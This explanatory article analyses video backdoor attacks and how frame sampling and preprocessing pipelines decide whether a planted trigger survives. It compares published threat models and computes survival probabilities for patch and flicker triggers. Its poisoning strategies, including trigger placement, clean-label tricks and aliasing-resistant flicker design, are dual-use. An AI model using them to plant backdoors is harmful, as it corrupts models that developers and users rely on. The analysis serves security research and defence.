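# Video backdoor attacks under unknown frame sampling and preprocessing

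## How video backdoors work and what happens to a video before training

A video backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained video model give an output the attacker chose in advance when a particular pattern appears in the video. On other videos, the model usually works normally, for example by naming the action in a clip or answering a question about a film. The attacker plants the rule by altering part of the training data, or by training the model and passing it on. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) extended backdoor attacks from still images to video. Researchers have since built backdoors into video object detectors and video generators, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025). Action recognition, where a model picks one label for a whole video, is the simplest setting for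 measuring backdoors.

Before a video reaches the model, software usually discards most of the frames, shrinks and crops the rest, and rescales the colours. These steps form the pipeline, and any of them can damage the pattern the attacker added.

### A patch and a changed label

Suppose a company trains a model to tell ten sports apart, using 1,000 labelled videos, 100 of each sport. An attacker who can add files to the collection takes 50 videos of sports other than archery, paints a small yellow square in the bottom right corner of every frame, and changes their labels to "archery". Training adjusts the model towards whatever predicts the labels, and the square predicts "archery" very well. The trained model still labels ordinary swimming and tennis videos correctly, but it labels a swimming video "archery" when the square is added.

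The square is the trigger, and archery is the target class. The poisoning rate, the share of all training videos that the attacker has altered, is 5%.

Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test videos without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test videos from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Write *f* for the model, *t* for the target class and *G(x)* for the video *x* with the trigger added. For a test set of videos *x* with true labels *y*,

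$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test videos with } y \neq t \text{ and } f(G(x)) = t}{\text{number of test videos with } y \neq t}$$

Suppose the company keeps another 200 videos for testing, 20 of each sport. The model labels 180 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. When the square is added to the 180 test videos that do not show archery, the model labels 171 of them "archery", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%.

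The condition *y ≠ t* excludes videos that already belong to the target class, so that correct classifications don't count as successful attacks. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes it in its definition, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without it. If the square had no effect, the model might still label 18 of the 20 archery videos as archery, along with two of the 180 videos from other classes. The ASR would be 1.1% over those 180 videos but 10% over all 200. With a hundred classes the gap shrinks to about one percentage point, but on a ten-class subset a reader could mistake ordinary accuracy for a weak backdoor.

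Hammoud and colleagues used a plain patch of this kind to alter 10% of the training videos in UCF-101, a standard collection of short clips in 101 action classes. The backdoored model had an ASR of 99.63%. Its accuracy was 93.95%, the same as a clean model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned videos, so anyone who inspects the training data can find mismatches, such as swimming videos labelled as archery. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only videos that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. This is harder to spot but also harder to do, because a model can recognise archery from the bow without relying much on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues tested a clean-label method that had an attack success rate of 78.2% on a set of tiny images, and its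 rate on UCF-101 was 1.1%. Optimising the trigger against a clean model raised the UCF-101 rate to 82.2%.

The poisoning rates in these two papers are not directly comparable. Hammoud and colleagues' 10% is a share of all the training data. Zhao and colleagues altered 30% of the target class, but their dataset has 101 classes of roughly equal size, so this is only about 0.3% of the whole, far less than 10%.

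Both groups also used HMDB-51, a collection of human movements in 51 classes. The two datasets are small compared with the later Kinetics dataset, which has about a hundred times as much data, according to the I3D abstract reproduced in *Action Recognition Models*, the model catalogue of the open-source toolkit MMAction2. A 3D convolutional network, such as I3D or SlowFast, slides small filters over height, width and time together, so it can detect motion directly. Other systems use an image network to turn each frame into a list of features, and pass the lists in order to a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. A transformer, such as MViTv2, divides the clip into small pieces and computes how much each piece should draw on the others.

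### One video on its way to the model

MMAction2's *Customize Data Pipeline* gives a complete training pipeline for SlowFast. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second, which has 300 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, would pass through it as follows.

Decoding, which rebuilds the pictures from a compressed file, comes first in principle. The file stores some frames whole, called key frames, and describes the others largely by how they differ from their neighbours. To save work, however, the toolkit reads the number of frames, chooses the frame numbers it needs and decodes only those. The choice depends on the frame count, not the content of the pictures, so a frame with a trigger in it is no more likely to be selected than the one beside it. The toolkit's reference page, MMAction2's *mmaction.apis*, also describes a faster decoding mode that returns only key frames. In that mode, requests for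 frames 137 and 139 might both return frame 120.

Frame sampling is the choice of which frames to use from a video. This pipeline starts at a random frame and takes every second frame (a stride of 2) until it has a clip of 32 frames. If it starts at frame 100, the clip contains frames 100, 102, 104 and so on up to 162. The clip spans about two seconds of the ten-second video, and that training step doesn't use the other eight seconds.

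Next, the pipeline resizes each frame so that the shorter side has 256 pixels. The picture becomes 455 by 256, and a yellow square 36 pixels wide shrinks to about 13.

Preprocessing then cuts out a random rectangle and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels. By default, the rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the picture. Half of the time, preprocessing also mirrors the clip from left to right. A trigger square placed in the bottom right corner may become larger, move to the left, or be cropped out.

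Normalisation shifts and rescales the colour values into a range that suits training. MMAction2 does this last, on whole batches of videos.

The remaining block has 3 × 32 × 224 × 224 values, for three colour channels, 32 frames and the pixels of each frame. That is 4.8 million values, about 0.6% of the 829 million in the fully decoded original. Each time training returns to the same video, the pipeline again picks at random where to start, which rectangle to crop and whether to flip the frames.

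### Four ways of choosing frames

A run of nearby frames is only one way to sample. The table applies the four common methods to the same 300-frame video.

| Method | Frames taken | Same frames each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 8 frames: 18, 56, 93, 131, 168, 206, 243, 281 | Yes |
| One random frame per segment | 8 frames, one from each eighth of the video | No |
| Run of neighbouring frames | 32 frames with a stride of 2, spanning 63 frames | No, the start is random in training |
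| Fixed number per second | 10 frames at 1 per second, 20 at 2 per second | Yes |

The evenly spaced frames follow a rule that Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before Watching*, give for taking *K* frames from a video of *N*. It divides the video into *K* equal parts and takes the middle of each, rounded down:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{K}\left(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \right\rfloor, \quad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$$

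Segment sampling divides a video into parts and picks a random frame from each, so the sampled frames cover the whole video. MMAction2 uses this method for TSN and TSM, two networks that build on image models, and its example uses eight segments.

MMAction2's *Tutorial 1* explains the toolkit's shorthand for runs of neighbouring frames, which gives clip length, stride and number of clips, in that order. The SlowFast setting above is 32x2x1, and other entries in the catalogue include 8x8x1 and 16x4x1. All three cover about two seconds at 30 frames per second, but 8x8x1 keeps every eighth frame, while 32x2x1 keeps every other frame. C3D, an older 3D convolutional network, uses 16x1x1, which is sixteen consecutive frames, or roughly half a second.

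Spacing can also be measured in time. The machine-learning library PyTorch supports both methods. Its *clips_at_random_indices* function counts in frames and takes consecutive ones by default, while *clips_at_random_timestamps* counts in seconds. If a video is re-saved at 60 frames per second instead of 30, a stride of two frames covers half as much time, while a fixed spacing in seconds spans twice as many frames. MMAction2 can avoid this discrepancy by converting every video to the same frame rate before sampling. If a video is too short to fill the clip, MMAction2 either loops back to the beginning or repeats the last frame.

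Knowing the nominal sampling rate is not enough to work out which frames a model received. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) lists the frames that Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about videos, takes from a five-second clip of 150 frames. At one frame per second, it receives frames 0, 50, 99 and 149. The midpoint rule selects frames 18, 56, 93 and 131 from the same clip, which are also evenly spaced but include none of the same frames. Halving Qwen3-VL's rate to one frame every two seconds doesn't change which frames it receives, because the software rounds five frames down to four at the higher rate and raises two and a half to its minimum of four at the lower rate.

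### Averaging at test time

Random variation helps training, but test results should be stable, so the pipeline changes for testing. For SlowFast, MMAction2 draws one random clip from each video during training and ten evenly spaced clips during testing. Many models in the catalogue also use three crops of each clip, which gives 30 views of one video and 30 sets of class scores. Samplers that pick a random frame from each segment can still do so during testing, but with a fixed random seed so that repeated tests use the same frames.

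The software then averages the scores. With *M* views, and *pᵢ(c)* as the probability that the model gives to class *c* in view *i*, the final score is

$$\bar{p}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(c)$$

and the class with the highest average becomes the prediction. MMAction2's *getting started* describes this version and an alternative that averages the raw scores before any conversion into probabilities. The choice can matter for a backdoor. With probabilities, one view out of 30 can add at most a thirtieth to the average of any class. Raw scores have no such ceiling, and a single view with an extreme score can outweigh several others.

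Suppose a swimming video has ten test clips, and the yellow square is visible in three of them. In those three, the model gives archery a probability of 0.9 and swimming 0.05. In the other seven, it gives archery 0.02 and swimming 0.8. The averages are 0.28 for archery and 0.58 for swimming, so the test counts the attack as failed, even though the backdoor worked in every clip that contained its trigger. A system that took one of these clips at random would answer "archery" three times in ten.

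Test protocols differ enough to affect comparisons. MMAction2 lists ten clips with three crops each for I3D on Kinetics, ten clips with one crop for C3D on UCF-101, and five clips with one crop for the smaller versions of MViTv2 on Kinetics. For MViTv2 on Something-Something V2, it lists one clip of evenly spaced frames with three crops. An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the model and the test protocol, so an ASR reported without the protocol is incomplete.

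### How video-language models sample

Models that answer questions about a video in text often sample fewer frames per second. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame per second, which developers can change, and warns that fast action may lose detail. At the default rate, the ten-second video would yield about ten frames. *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark for recognising specialised actions, used each tested model's recommended setting: one frame per second for GPT and Gemini, two for Qwen3-VL, and up to 48 evenly spaced frames for InternVL3.5.

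Some systems switch sampling methods for longer videos. For its own training runs on Molmo2, another open model, *VideoNet* took four frames per second from videos up to 16 seconds long and 64 evenly spaced frames from longer ones. A ten-second video therefore yields 40 frames, and a one-minute video yields 64, or roughly one per second. When the number of frames is fixed, the gap between sampled frames grows with the length of the video, as *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In video recorded at 30 frames per second, 48 evenly spaced samples are about six frames apart over ten seconds, but 375 frames, or 12.5 seconds, apart over ten minutes.

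Resolution also varies. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding, gave every model 128 evenly spaced frames but resized them to suit each model, with the shorter side between 336 and 512 pixels. Commercial systems may also process their input in undocumented ways. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash with about one frame per second, but notes that such figures describe only the frames supplied, not how the system processes them internally.

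Since September 2026, some Gemini models have also had a mode with no fixed sampling rate, though the fixed rate remains the default. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes how the model searches the video in several steps, loads the parts it needs for the question and can go back over a section at a higher frame rate. Yu and colleagues built a similar system in which a language model plans where to look next and when to stop. With either approach, the frames the model receives can depend on the question, so whoever prepares the file cannot list them beforehand.

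### The trigger in the file and the trigger in the clip

The attacker turns a video *x* into *G(x)*, but the model trains on *P(G(x))*, where *P* is the preprocessing pipeline. With random sampling and cropping, *P* is different on every pass. Hammoud and colleagues point out that a trigger can be lost if the sampler skips the one frame that contains it or the crop removes the corner where it sits.

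Frame sampling or preprocessing can remove the trigger, such as a yellow square, from a poisoned training video. In a dirty-label attack, this leaves an ordinary mislabelled video, such as a swimming video marked "archery", which tends to lower clean accuracy and contributes nothing to the backdoor. In a clean-label attack, it leaves a correctly labelled archery video. In both cases, the model trains on fewer triggered videos than the attacker altered. At test time, the triggered video goes through a pipeline again, perhaps with different settings.

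In their main experiments, which produced the ASR of 99.63% on UCF-101, Hammoud and colleagues added the trigger to every frame of clips that had already been sampled, in both training and testing, so frame sampling could not remove it. An attacker who controls the training can do this, but one who can only add files to somebody else's dataset has to place the trigger before the sampler runs.

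## What the attacker knows about the pipeline

Every attack success rate (ASR) holds for a particular kind of attacker, described in a threat model that states what the attacker wants, can see and can change. How well an ASR carries over to a real pipeline depends largely on whether the attacker knows how the victim samples frames and whether the trigger is inserted before or after sampling. Threat models often omit this order, so readers have to look for it in the experimental settings.

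### The contractor and the data supplier

Suppose the company with the ten sports hires a contractor to train its model on the labelled videos. Because the contractor runs the training, it knows the clip length, the stride and the crop size. A dishonest contractor can add the yellow square to each clip after the software has sampled it, then hand back the trained model.

Now suppose the company trains the model itself but buys some of the training videos. A dishonest supplier can alter those videos, but the company's software will later discard most of their frames, and the supplier can't choose which ones. The supplier may not even know what kind of model the company is training.

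Hammoud and colleagues assume the attacker is a contractor who trains a model for a customer. The customer supplies the training data and network architecture, and accepts the finished model only if it does well on a private validation set. An attacker who publishes a ready-made model is in much the same position. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, the attacker fine-tunes an existing model that outlines objects in videos, then releases it. Many providers publish a model's weights but keep the training videos private, so users have no data to inspect.

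*BadDreamer* (2026) assumes that the attacker supplies data to a developer who is fine-tuning a world model, which predicts what a self-driving car will see next. The attacker can slip a small share of poisoned video sequences into the fine-tuning data but cannot change the action labels or the software that makes the car's decisions. The threat model does not mention frame sampling.

### Learning the backdoor and activating it

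The training pipeline, $P_{\text{train}}$, may differ from the finished system's pipeline, $P_{\text{use}}$. If the attacker adds the trigger to stored files, the model learns from $P_{\text{train}}(G(x))$ and later receives $P_{\text{use}}(G(x))$.

A contractor controls $P_{\text{train}}$ but not necessarily $P_{\text{use}}$, because the customer runs the finished model and can change its stride, crop or frame rate. *BadAction* (2026), which studies models that generate video in response to a user's actions, explicitly assumes an attacker who controls the data and the fine-tuning but cannot influence the pipeline at deployment. Its trigger is a sequence of user actions, so dropping video frames would not remove it. A trigger in the picture is more vulnerable to a change of settings.

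Hammoud and colleagues describe how the contractor can avoid this. If the system takes 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker can submit a triggered video of exactly that size, which leaves nothing to skip or crop. They add that a system could prevent this by requiring longer videos. A stride above one would also interfere. With a stride of 2, MMAction2 would take every second frame of a 32-frame video and fill the other half of the clip by looping or repeating frames. This would not affect a trigger that places a square in every frame, but it would alter one that depends on frame order.

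For systems that require longer videos, Hammoud and colleagues recommend adding the trigger to only one frame of each poisoned training clip, as if sampling had dropped all the others. A contractor can do this because the clip has already been sampled, whereas a supplier has only the stored file.

### Four threat models compared

In the three other threat models compared here, the attacker only contributes data. One is the clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in which the attacker spreads a faint trigger across all the frames of a video and changes the labels.

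A face login system has to tell a live person from a recording held up to its camera. In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) plant a backdoor that makes such a system accept recordings as live. Their trigger is a slight flicker in the picture's blue component.

| Paper | Attacker's role | Knows the architecture? | Knows the frame sampling? | Where the trigger goes in |
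|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and colleagues | Contractor | Yes | Yes | Clips that are already sampled |
| Zhao and colleagues | Data supplier who can also see the training set | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Data supplier | No | Not mentioned in the threat model, but assumed in the main experiments | Videos already reduced to 32 frames |
| Guo and colleagues | Data supplier whose files the trainer inspects | No | Not mentioned | Videos already resized and cut to 50 frames |

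In their threat model, Li and colleagues call the attack black-box, meaning only that the attacker does not know the structure of the network. In their experimental settings, they add every trigger to videos that are already down-sampled, and alongside the results they acknowledge that they "simply assume" the attacker knows the sampling method and applies it first.

Zhao and colleagues state a stricter threat model. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data but no other training settings, and so does not know the frame sampling. But the attacker needs a clean model to optimise the trigger against, and in the experiments Zhao and colleagues used their own clean models. Their I3D model took 64 frames from each video, and their recurrent model kept one frame in five. The attacker in the experiments therefore had a model that sampled frames as the victim did, whereas an attacker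 limited to the stated knowledge would have had to guess the sampling.

The optimisation also adds the trigger directly to the network's input, and the resulting pattern varies from frame to frame. This pattern fits the frames the model receives, but it is unclear how it would map onto the frames of the stored file. Since Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they poisoned the videos before or after sampling, their main attack success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker does not know how frames are sampled.

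Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who trains a substitute model with a different architecture from the victim's. The substitute is built on AlexNet, an early image network, while the victim uses a newer image network or I3D. Both models use the same 50-frame videos, so the test varies the architecture but not the sampling. Li and colleagues attacked several architectures, but their evidence is limited in the same way, because a trigger that works on many networks may still fail when a pipeline skips different frames.

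Researchers also disagree about how much data an attacker could plausibly reach. Li and colleagues criticise Zhao and colleagues for assuming the attacker has the clean training set, which they consider impractical. In Li and colleagues' own main experiments, the attacker alters and mislabels 20% of the training videos in each class. That is a large share for one supplier, and the attack depends on the customer not checking labels.

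In Guo and colleagues' scenario, the customer checks for mislabelled videos and removes them, so the attacker has to leave the labels correct and keep the flicker too faint to notice. An attacker who picks videos at random needs to see only those videos. The more effective method is to pick the live videos that are hardest for the substitute model to recognise, which requires seeing all or most of the training set. At one of the tested poisoning rates, 30% of the live class, the attacker alters 123 of 410 live videos, or just under 8% of the whole training set.

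### Inserting the trigger before or after sampling

When a data supplier plants the trigger $G$ in a video $x$, preprocessing $P$ happens afterwards, so the model receives $P(G(x))$. In their main experiments, Hammoud, Li and Guo and their colleagues sample or cut the video before adding the trigger, so the model receives $G(P(x))$.

If the yellow square appears only in frame 137 of the ten-second, 300-frame video, a clip that starts at frame 100 with a stride of 2 misses it because the clip contains only even-numbered frames. When a researcher samples the clip first and then adds the square to one of its 32 frames, the square is always in the model's input. The ASR measured this way therefore doesn't reflect any loss from skipped frames.

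In a known-pipeline test, the researcher designs the trigger for the victim's own frame sampling and preprocessing, or inserts it after them. In an unknown-pipeline test, the original video already contains a fixed trigger when it goes through a pipeline that the trigger's maker did not choose. A known-pipeline test suits a contractor who can also control what the finished system receives. For a data supplier, it measures how well the model learns the trigger and responds to it when it arrives intact.

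How much the order matters depends on the trigger. If the square sits in the same corner of every frame, any selection of frames will contain it, so $P(G(x))$ and $G(P(x))$ are the same with respect to sampling, though cropping can still remove the square. For this sort of trigger, an ASR from a known-pipeline test is a fair guide to the ASR when a pipeline skips frames.

The order matters more for a trigger that occupies only a few frames. Besides patches, Hammoud and colleagues tried motion blur and compression glitches as triggers. Their supplementary material lists five altered frames, without specifying whether they belong to the sampled clip or the original video. Five frames are about 16% of a 32-frame clip but less than 2% of a 300-frame video, where a sampler could easily miss them.

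Knowing how the pipeline samples frames matters for a trigger that changes over time. Guo and colleagues use a flicker that alternates between a normal and a slightly dimmed frame. Their model receives 50 consecutive frames, so the alternation reaches it intact. A pipeline that took every second frame would remove the flicker, because it would collect only normal frames or only dimmed ones.

The trigger that Li and colleagues use is harder to trace back to the stored file. They apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a video as a sum of waves across the picture and over time, and strengthen some of the waves. The calculation depends on how many frames the video has. Their settings strengthen waves 35 to 44 on the time axis, but in their numbering a 32-frame video has only waves 0 to 31. Either the transform covered more frames than the text implies or the numbering is wrong, so anyone who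 wants to predict the effect of a different sampler would have to check the code.

### An unknown pipeline that stays the same

Because a real attacker might not know how frames will be sampled, Li and colleagues added a test for this case. They put the trigger into a 32-frame video, reduced the video to 16 frames and trained a model on the result. The ASR stayed above 96%. This is a mild test of an unknown pipeline because half of the frames survive, whereas sampling 32 frames from the 300-frame video keeps about a tenth. They also describe only one reduction, with no change of sampling between training and use.

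An attacker can succeed without knowing the pipeline if the pipeline processes videos the same way during training and when the attacker tries to activate the backdoor. Suppose an attacker who supplies training videos adds a yellow square that repeatedly appears for eight frames and disappears for eight. With a stride of 2, the model sees four frames with the square and then four without. The model can learn this pattern even though the attacker did not plan it, and the same stride will reproduce it at activation.

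If the company later changes the stride to 8, the square appears in every other sampled frame. With a stride of 16, it appears in all of them or none, depending on where the clip starts. The model has not learned either pattern as a trigger. It might still respond, especially if it learned to detect the square regardless of its timing, but an experiment with one fixed stride cannot show whether it would.

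The attacker can benefit even if the training and test pipelines pick different frames. MMAction2's training and test clips for SlowFast start at different frames but use the same stride, so the square keeps the same timing pattern in both. A constant pipeline does not help the attacker if it always removes the trigger, because the model then cannot learn it.

Some differences between training and use help the attacker. Guo and colleagues used a faint flicker in training, where the customer might notice it, and a stronger one to activate the backdoor, which raised the ASR. They say the flicker's timing, unlike its strength, has to match between training and use. They kept the timing the same in all their tests, so they did not measure how much a mismatch would lower the ASR.

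In the login system that Guo and colleagues describe, a frame-rate mismatch is quite likely, because the attacker plays a video on a screen and the system's camera records the screen at its own frame rate. In their experiments, they added the flicker digitally to existing camera recordings, so the camera could not disturb its timing. They leave testing the attack in front of a real camera to future research.

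## Calculating how much of a trigger survives frame sampling

When a data supplier plants a trigger in stored files, the probability that the trigger survives frame sampling depends on how it is arranged over time and can often be calculated. The sampler can miss a yellow square that appears on only a few frames. A flicker consists of differences between frames, so the sampler can select many altered frames and still erase the flicker or change its speed.

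### A square on ten frames out of 300

Suppose the supplier puts the square on ten consecutive frames of the ten-second, 300-frame video, and the model takes 16 frames. If the software draws the 16 at random, the chance of missing the square is the number of ways to choose 16 frames from the 290 clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 16 from all 300:

$$\frac{\binom{290}{16}}{\binom{300}{16}} = \frac{290}{300}\cdot\frac{289}{299}\cdots\frac{275}{285} \approx 0.57$$

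The square therefore reaches the model in about 43% of draws.

Sixteen evenly spaced frames are 300/16 = 18.75 frames apart. If the first one falls at a random point within the first 18.75 frames, the chance that a sampled frame lands in the ten-frame block is 10/18.75, or about 53%. Two can never land in it, because the block is shorter than the gap. For a block of $B$ frames and a spacing of $d$ frames,

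$$P(\text{at least one triggered frame}) = \min\left(1, \frac{B}{d}\right)$$

Both methods sample an average of 16 × 10/300 = 0.53 triggered frames per clip. Random sampling sometimes picks two or more frames from the block, so more clips contain no triggered frames.

The midpoint rule described earlier has no random offset. From a 300-frame video it always takes frames 121 and 140 and nothing in between, so it misses a square on frames 125 to 134 but catches one on frames 135 to 144. Averaged over all possible positions, the chance of catching the square is 55%. But if every poisoned video has the same length and has the square on the same frames, either all of them keep the square or none does.

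A run of 32 consecutive frames can start at 269 positions in the video. It overlaps a ten-frame triggered block in the middle if it starts anywhere from 31 frames before the block's first frame to the block's last frame, which is 41 positions, or about 15%. If the block is at the very beginning of the video, only ten of the possible runs overlap it, less than 4%. With a stride of 2, the 32 frames span 63 frames of the original, and the chance of overlapping a mid-video block doubles to 30%, but the clip then contains at most five of the ten triggered frames.

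| Frames taken from the 300 | Chance of catching a ten-frame block in mid-video | Triggered frames in a clip that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 at random | 43% | 1.2 on average |
| 16 evenly spaced, random offset | 53% | Always 1 |
| 1 at random from each of 16 segments | About half | 1 or 2 |
| 32 consecutive | 15% | 7.8 on average |
| 32 with a stride of 2 | 30% | 4.4 on average |

The single-frame trigger that Hammoud and colleagues recommend to a contractor would work much worse for a supplier, because 16 evenly spaced frames would include it only about 5% of the time. Short triggers are also less likely to be sampled from long videos. If the model takes 16 frames from a ten-minute video, the sampled frames are 1,125 frames apart, and the chance of catching a ten-frame block falls below 1%.

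Ordinary video understanding has the same problem. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) uses a 130-second cooking video, in which one pour lasts from second 38 to second 39, to illustrate how 16 evenly spaced frames can easily miss such a segment. The frames would be about eight seconds apart, so the chance of catching a one-second event is 12%. The midpoint rule would take frames at 36.6 and 44.7 seconds and miss the pour.

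In a larger-scale measurement, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, inserted unrelated pictures into 8,000 short videos, each for less than a second and at a random moment. A sampler that took one frame every two seconds caught 12.9% of the inserts. By the formula above, that rate corresponds to an insert of about a quarter of a second.

The formula fails for samplers that choose frames by their content. Zhao, Fu and colleagues built one that divides a video into shots and takes two frames from each, one typical and one unusual. At the same frame budget, it caught 84.7% of the inserts. When they replaced the unusual frame with a second typical one, the rate dropped to 1.0%, far below the rate for even spacing. A content-aware sampler can therefore catch a brief trigger much more or much less often than the frame count suggests. TikTok's moderation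 pipeline uses the version that looks for unusual frames. That version caught fewer of the inserts when they were smaller pasted-in pictures (65%) rather than whole pictures, and a faint trigger might not look unusual at all.

### The effective poisoning rate

In training, a missed trigger means a poisoned video that does not poison. If $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate and $q$ the chance that a sampled clip still contains the trigger, the share of training clips that carry it is

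$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha q$$

In the ten-sports example, the attacker altered 50 of 1,000 training videos, a poisoning rate of 5%. If the square appears on ten mid-video frames and the model trains on runs of 32 consecutive frames, about 8 of the 50 altered videos will show the square in any one epoch (a full pass through the training data), so the effective poisoning rate is about 0.8%.

The other 42 clips are mislabelled videos without a trigger. The company has 100 real archery videos, so these 42 make up 28% of the 150 clips labelled "archery", and someone investigating a drop in clean accuracy may find them. Every clip that shows the square is labelled "archery", so the link between the two stays consistent, but the model gets fewer examples of it.

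Whether 0.8% is enough depends on the trigger and the network. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data, with every trigger intact, only one of four networks learned the backdoor well. At 5%, two did. Their trigger is not a yellow square, so the figures don't apply directly here, but they show that a loss of this size can matter.

Random sampling partly makes up for the loss, because the software draws a new clip from each video in every epoch. At about 15% per draw, the chance that a given poisoned video shows its trigger at least once in ten epochs is

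$$1-\left(1-\frac{41}{269}\right)^{10} \approx 0.81$$

About 40 of the 50 poisoned videos would therefore contribute at some point. The effective rate stays at 0.8%, since over the ten epochs the same videos supply about 424 mislabelled clips without a square and 76 with one. The attacker gains variety, because the training clips show the square on 40 different backgrounds. With a sampler that always picks the same frames, the square would appear in clips from the same videos every epoch.

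Redrawing frames has a similar effect when the finished system is in use. *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) proposes taking several random sets of frames from one video, because together they capture rare events that a fixed sampler misses. With four sets of 16 frames, the chance that at least one contains the ten-frame square rises from 43% to 89%. Whether a single set containing the square would change the answer depends on how the system combines the sets. SlowFast's ten overlapping test clips cover the whole 300-frame video, so the square is certain to be included. However, it appears in only about three of the clips, and averaging their results with the others can cancel its effect.

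These calculations count a clip as poisoned if it contains at least one triggered frame. A model trained on clips with eight squares may not react to a clip with one, so $q$ is an optimistic estimate for the attacker.

### A square on every frame

When the trigger is a square on every frame, $q = 1$ regardless of the stride, offset, frame rate or video length, so the effective poisoning rate equals the nominal rate.

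Hammoud and colleagues also tested versions of their triggers that change from frame to frame, such as a patch that appears in a new place in each frame. Every sampled frame still contains a patch. The stride changes the sequence of positions, but this would matter only if the model had learned the movement as well as the patch.

Current video-language models also handle lasting changes better than brief ones. In *The Low Frequency Trap*, Gemini 3.6 Flash received one frame per second and had to count events in simple animations. It reliably counted up to 12 changes of state when they came no faster than once a second, because each new state stayed on screen until the next. It could not reliably count even a single brief blink. The animations differed in other ways too, so persistence may not fully explain the difference.

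### A flicker

Guo and colleagues produce their blue flicker by multiplying every blue value in frame $j$ by

$$(1-D) + D\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}\right)$$

where $D$ is the strength, between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the period in frames. Their experiments use a period of 2 and, for the training videos, a strength of 0.07. The factor is then 1 on odd-numbered frames and 0.86 on even-numbered ones, so a blue value of 200 alternates between 200 and 172.

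A stride of 2 removes this flicker. Depending on the first frame sampled, the clip is either unchanged or has 14% less blue in every frame, which gives it a slight yellow tint. If the start is random, each happens half of the time. A model could still learn a backdoor from the half of the poisoned clips that have the tint. It would be a different backdoor from the one the attacker designed, and ordinary differences in lighting might trigger it.

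A stride of 3 leaves the flicker untouched. The sampler takes frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, which are alternately odd and even.

Most other periods turn into new ones, an effect known as aliasing. It also makes carriage wheels in old films appear to turn slowly or backwards: the camera records a wheel at intervals, and the eye fills in the smallest movement that fits. With a stride of $s$, the flicker goes through $s/T$ cycles between one sampled frame and the next. Whole cycles leave no mark, so only the distance to the nearest whole number counts, and the new period, in sampled frames, is

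$$T' = \frac{1}{\left|\,s/T - \text{nearest whole number}\,\right|}$$

For example, a flicker might repeat every 2.8 frames. At a stride of 2, it advances by 0.714 cycles per sampled frame, which is 0.286 short of a whole cycle, so it appears to repeat every 3.5 sampled frames. At a stride of 3, it advances by 1.071 cycles, which is 0.071 more than a whole cycle, so the rapid flicker appears as a slow change in brightness that repeats every 14 sampled frames. An eight-frame clip would show little more than half of that slow cycle.

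| Period in the file | Stride 2 | Stride 3 | Stride 4 | Stride 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | No flicker | 2 | No flicker | No flicker |
| 2.8 frames | 3.5 | 14 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 8 frames | 4 | 2.7 | 2 or no flicker | No flicker |
| 24 frames | 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

One entry has two outcomes because the result depends on the starting frame. A stride of 4 takes two samples from each eight-frame cycle. If the clip starts at frame 1, the samples fall on the brightest and darkest frames. If it starts at frame 3, both fall halfway between those extremes, so the sampled brightness never changes.

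A slow flicker survives larger strides but needs a longer clip. C3D's sixteen consecutive frames cover only two thirds of a 24-frame cycle, so the model would receive only part of the cycle, and which part would depend on where the clip begins.

In *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019) varied the brightness of the whole picture as a slow wave. They added the wave to the full video before the software picked its frames, as a data supplier would have to. Their model took 12 frames with a stride of 2 from video at 24 frames per second, so its sampling rate was 12 frames per second. Sampling can represent a flicker faithfully only below half the sampling rate, which here is 6 cycles per second. Bhalerao and colleagues tested frequencies from 0.25 cycles per second up to and including that limit.

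At the limit, their formula gives a wave that is zero on every even-numbered frame and alternates between its highest and lowest values on the odd-numbered ones. A clip of even-numbered frames would be slightly dark and would not flicker. With a stride of 4, the limit would drop to 3 cycles per second, and a wave at 5 cycles per second would look like a wave at 1 cycle per second. The attack succeeded at 4 cycles per second and above with the stride they used, but this is weak evidence about a victim who skips more frames.

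Real samplers are often less regular than a fixed stride. The midpoint rule rounds its frame numbers, so 16 frames from the 300-frame video are sometimes 18 and sometimes 19 apart. The model then receives a flicker with a period of 2 as dim, normal, normal, dim, normal, dim, dim, normal, and the same eight-frame pattern repeats once. If the video had 320 frames, the spacing would be exactly 20, every sampled frame would be normal, and the model would receive no trigger. A training set with videos of many lengths would therefore contain many versions of one flicker. Deliberately varying the stride from clip to clip would have the same effect.

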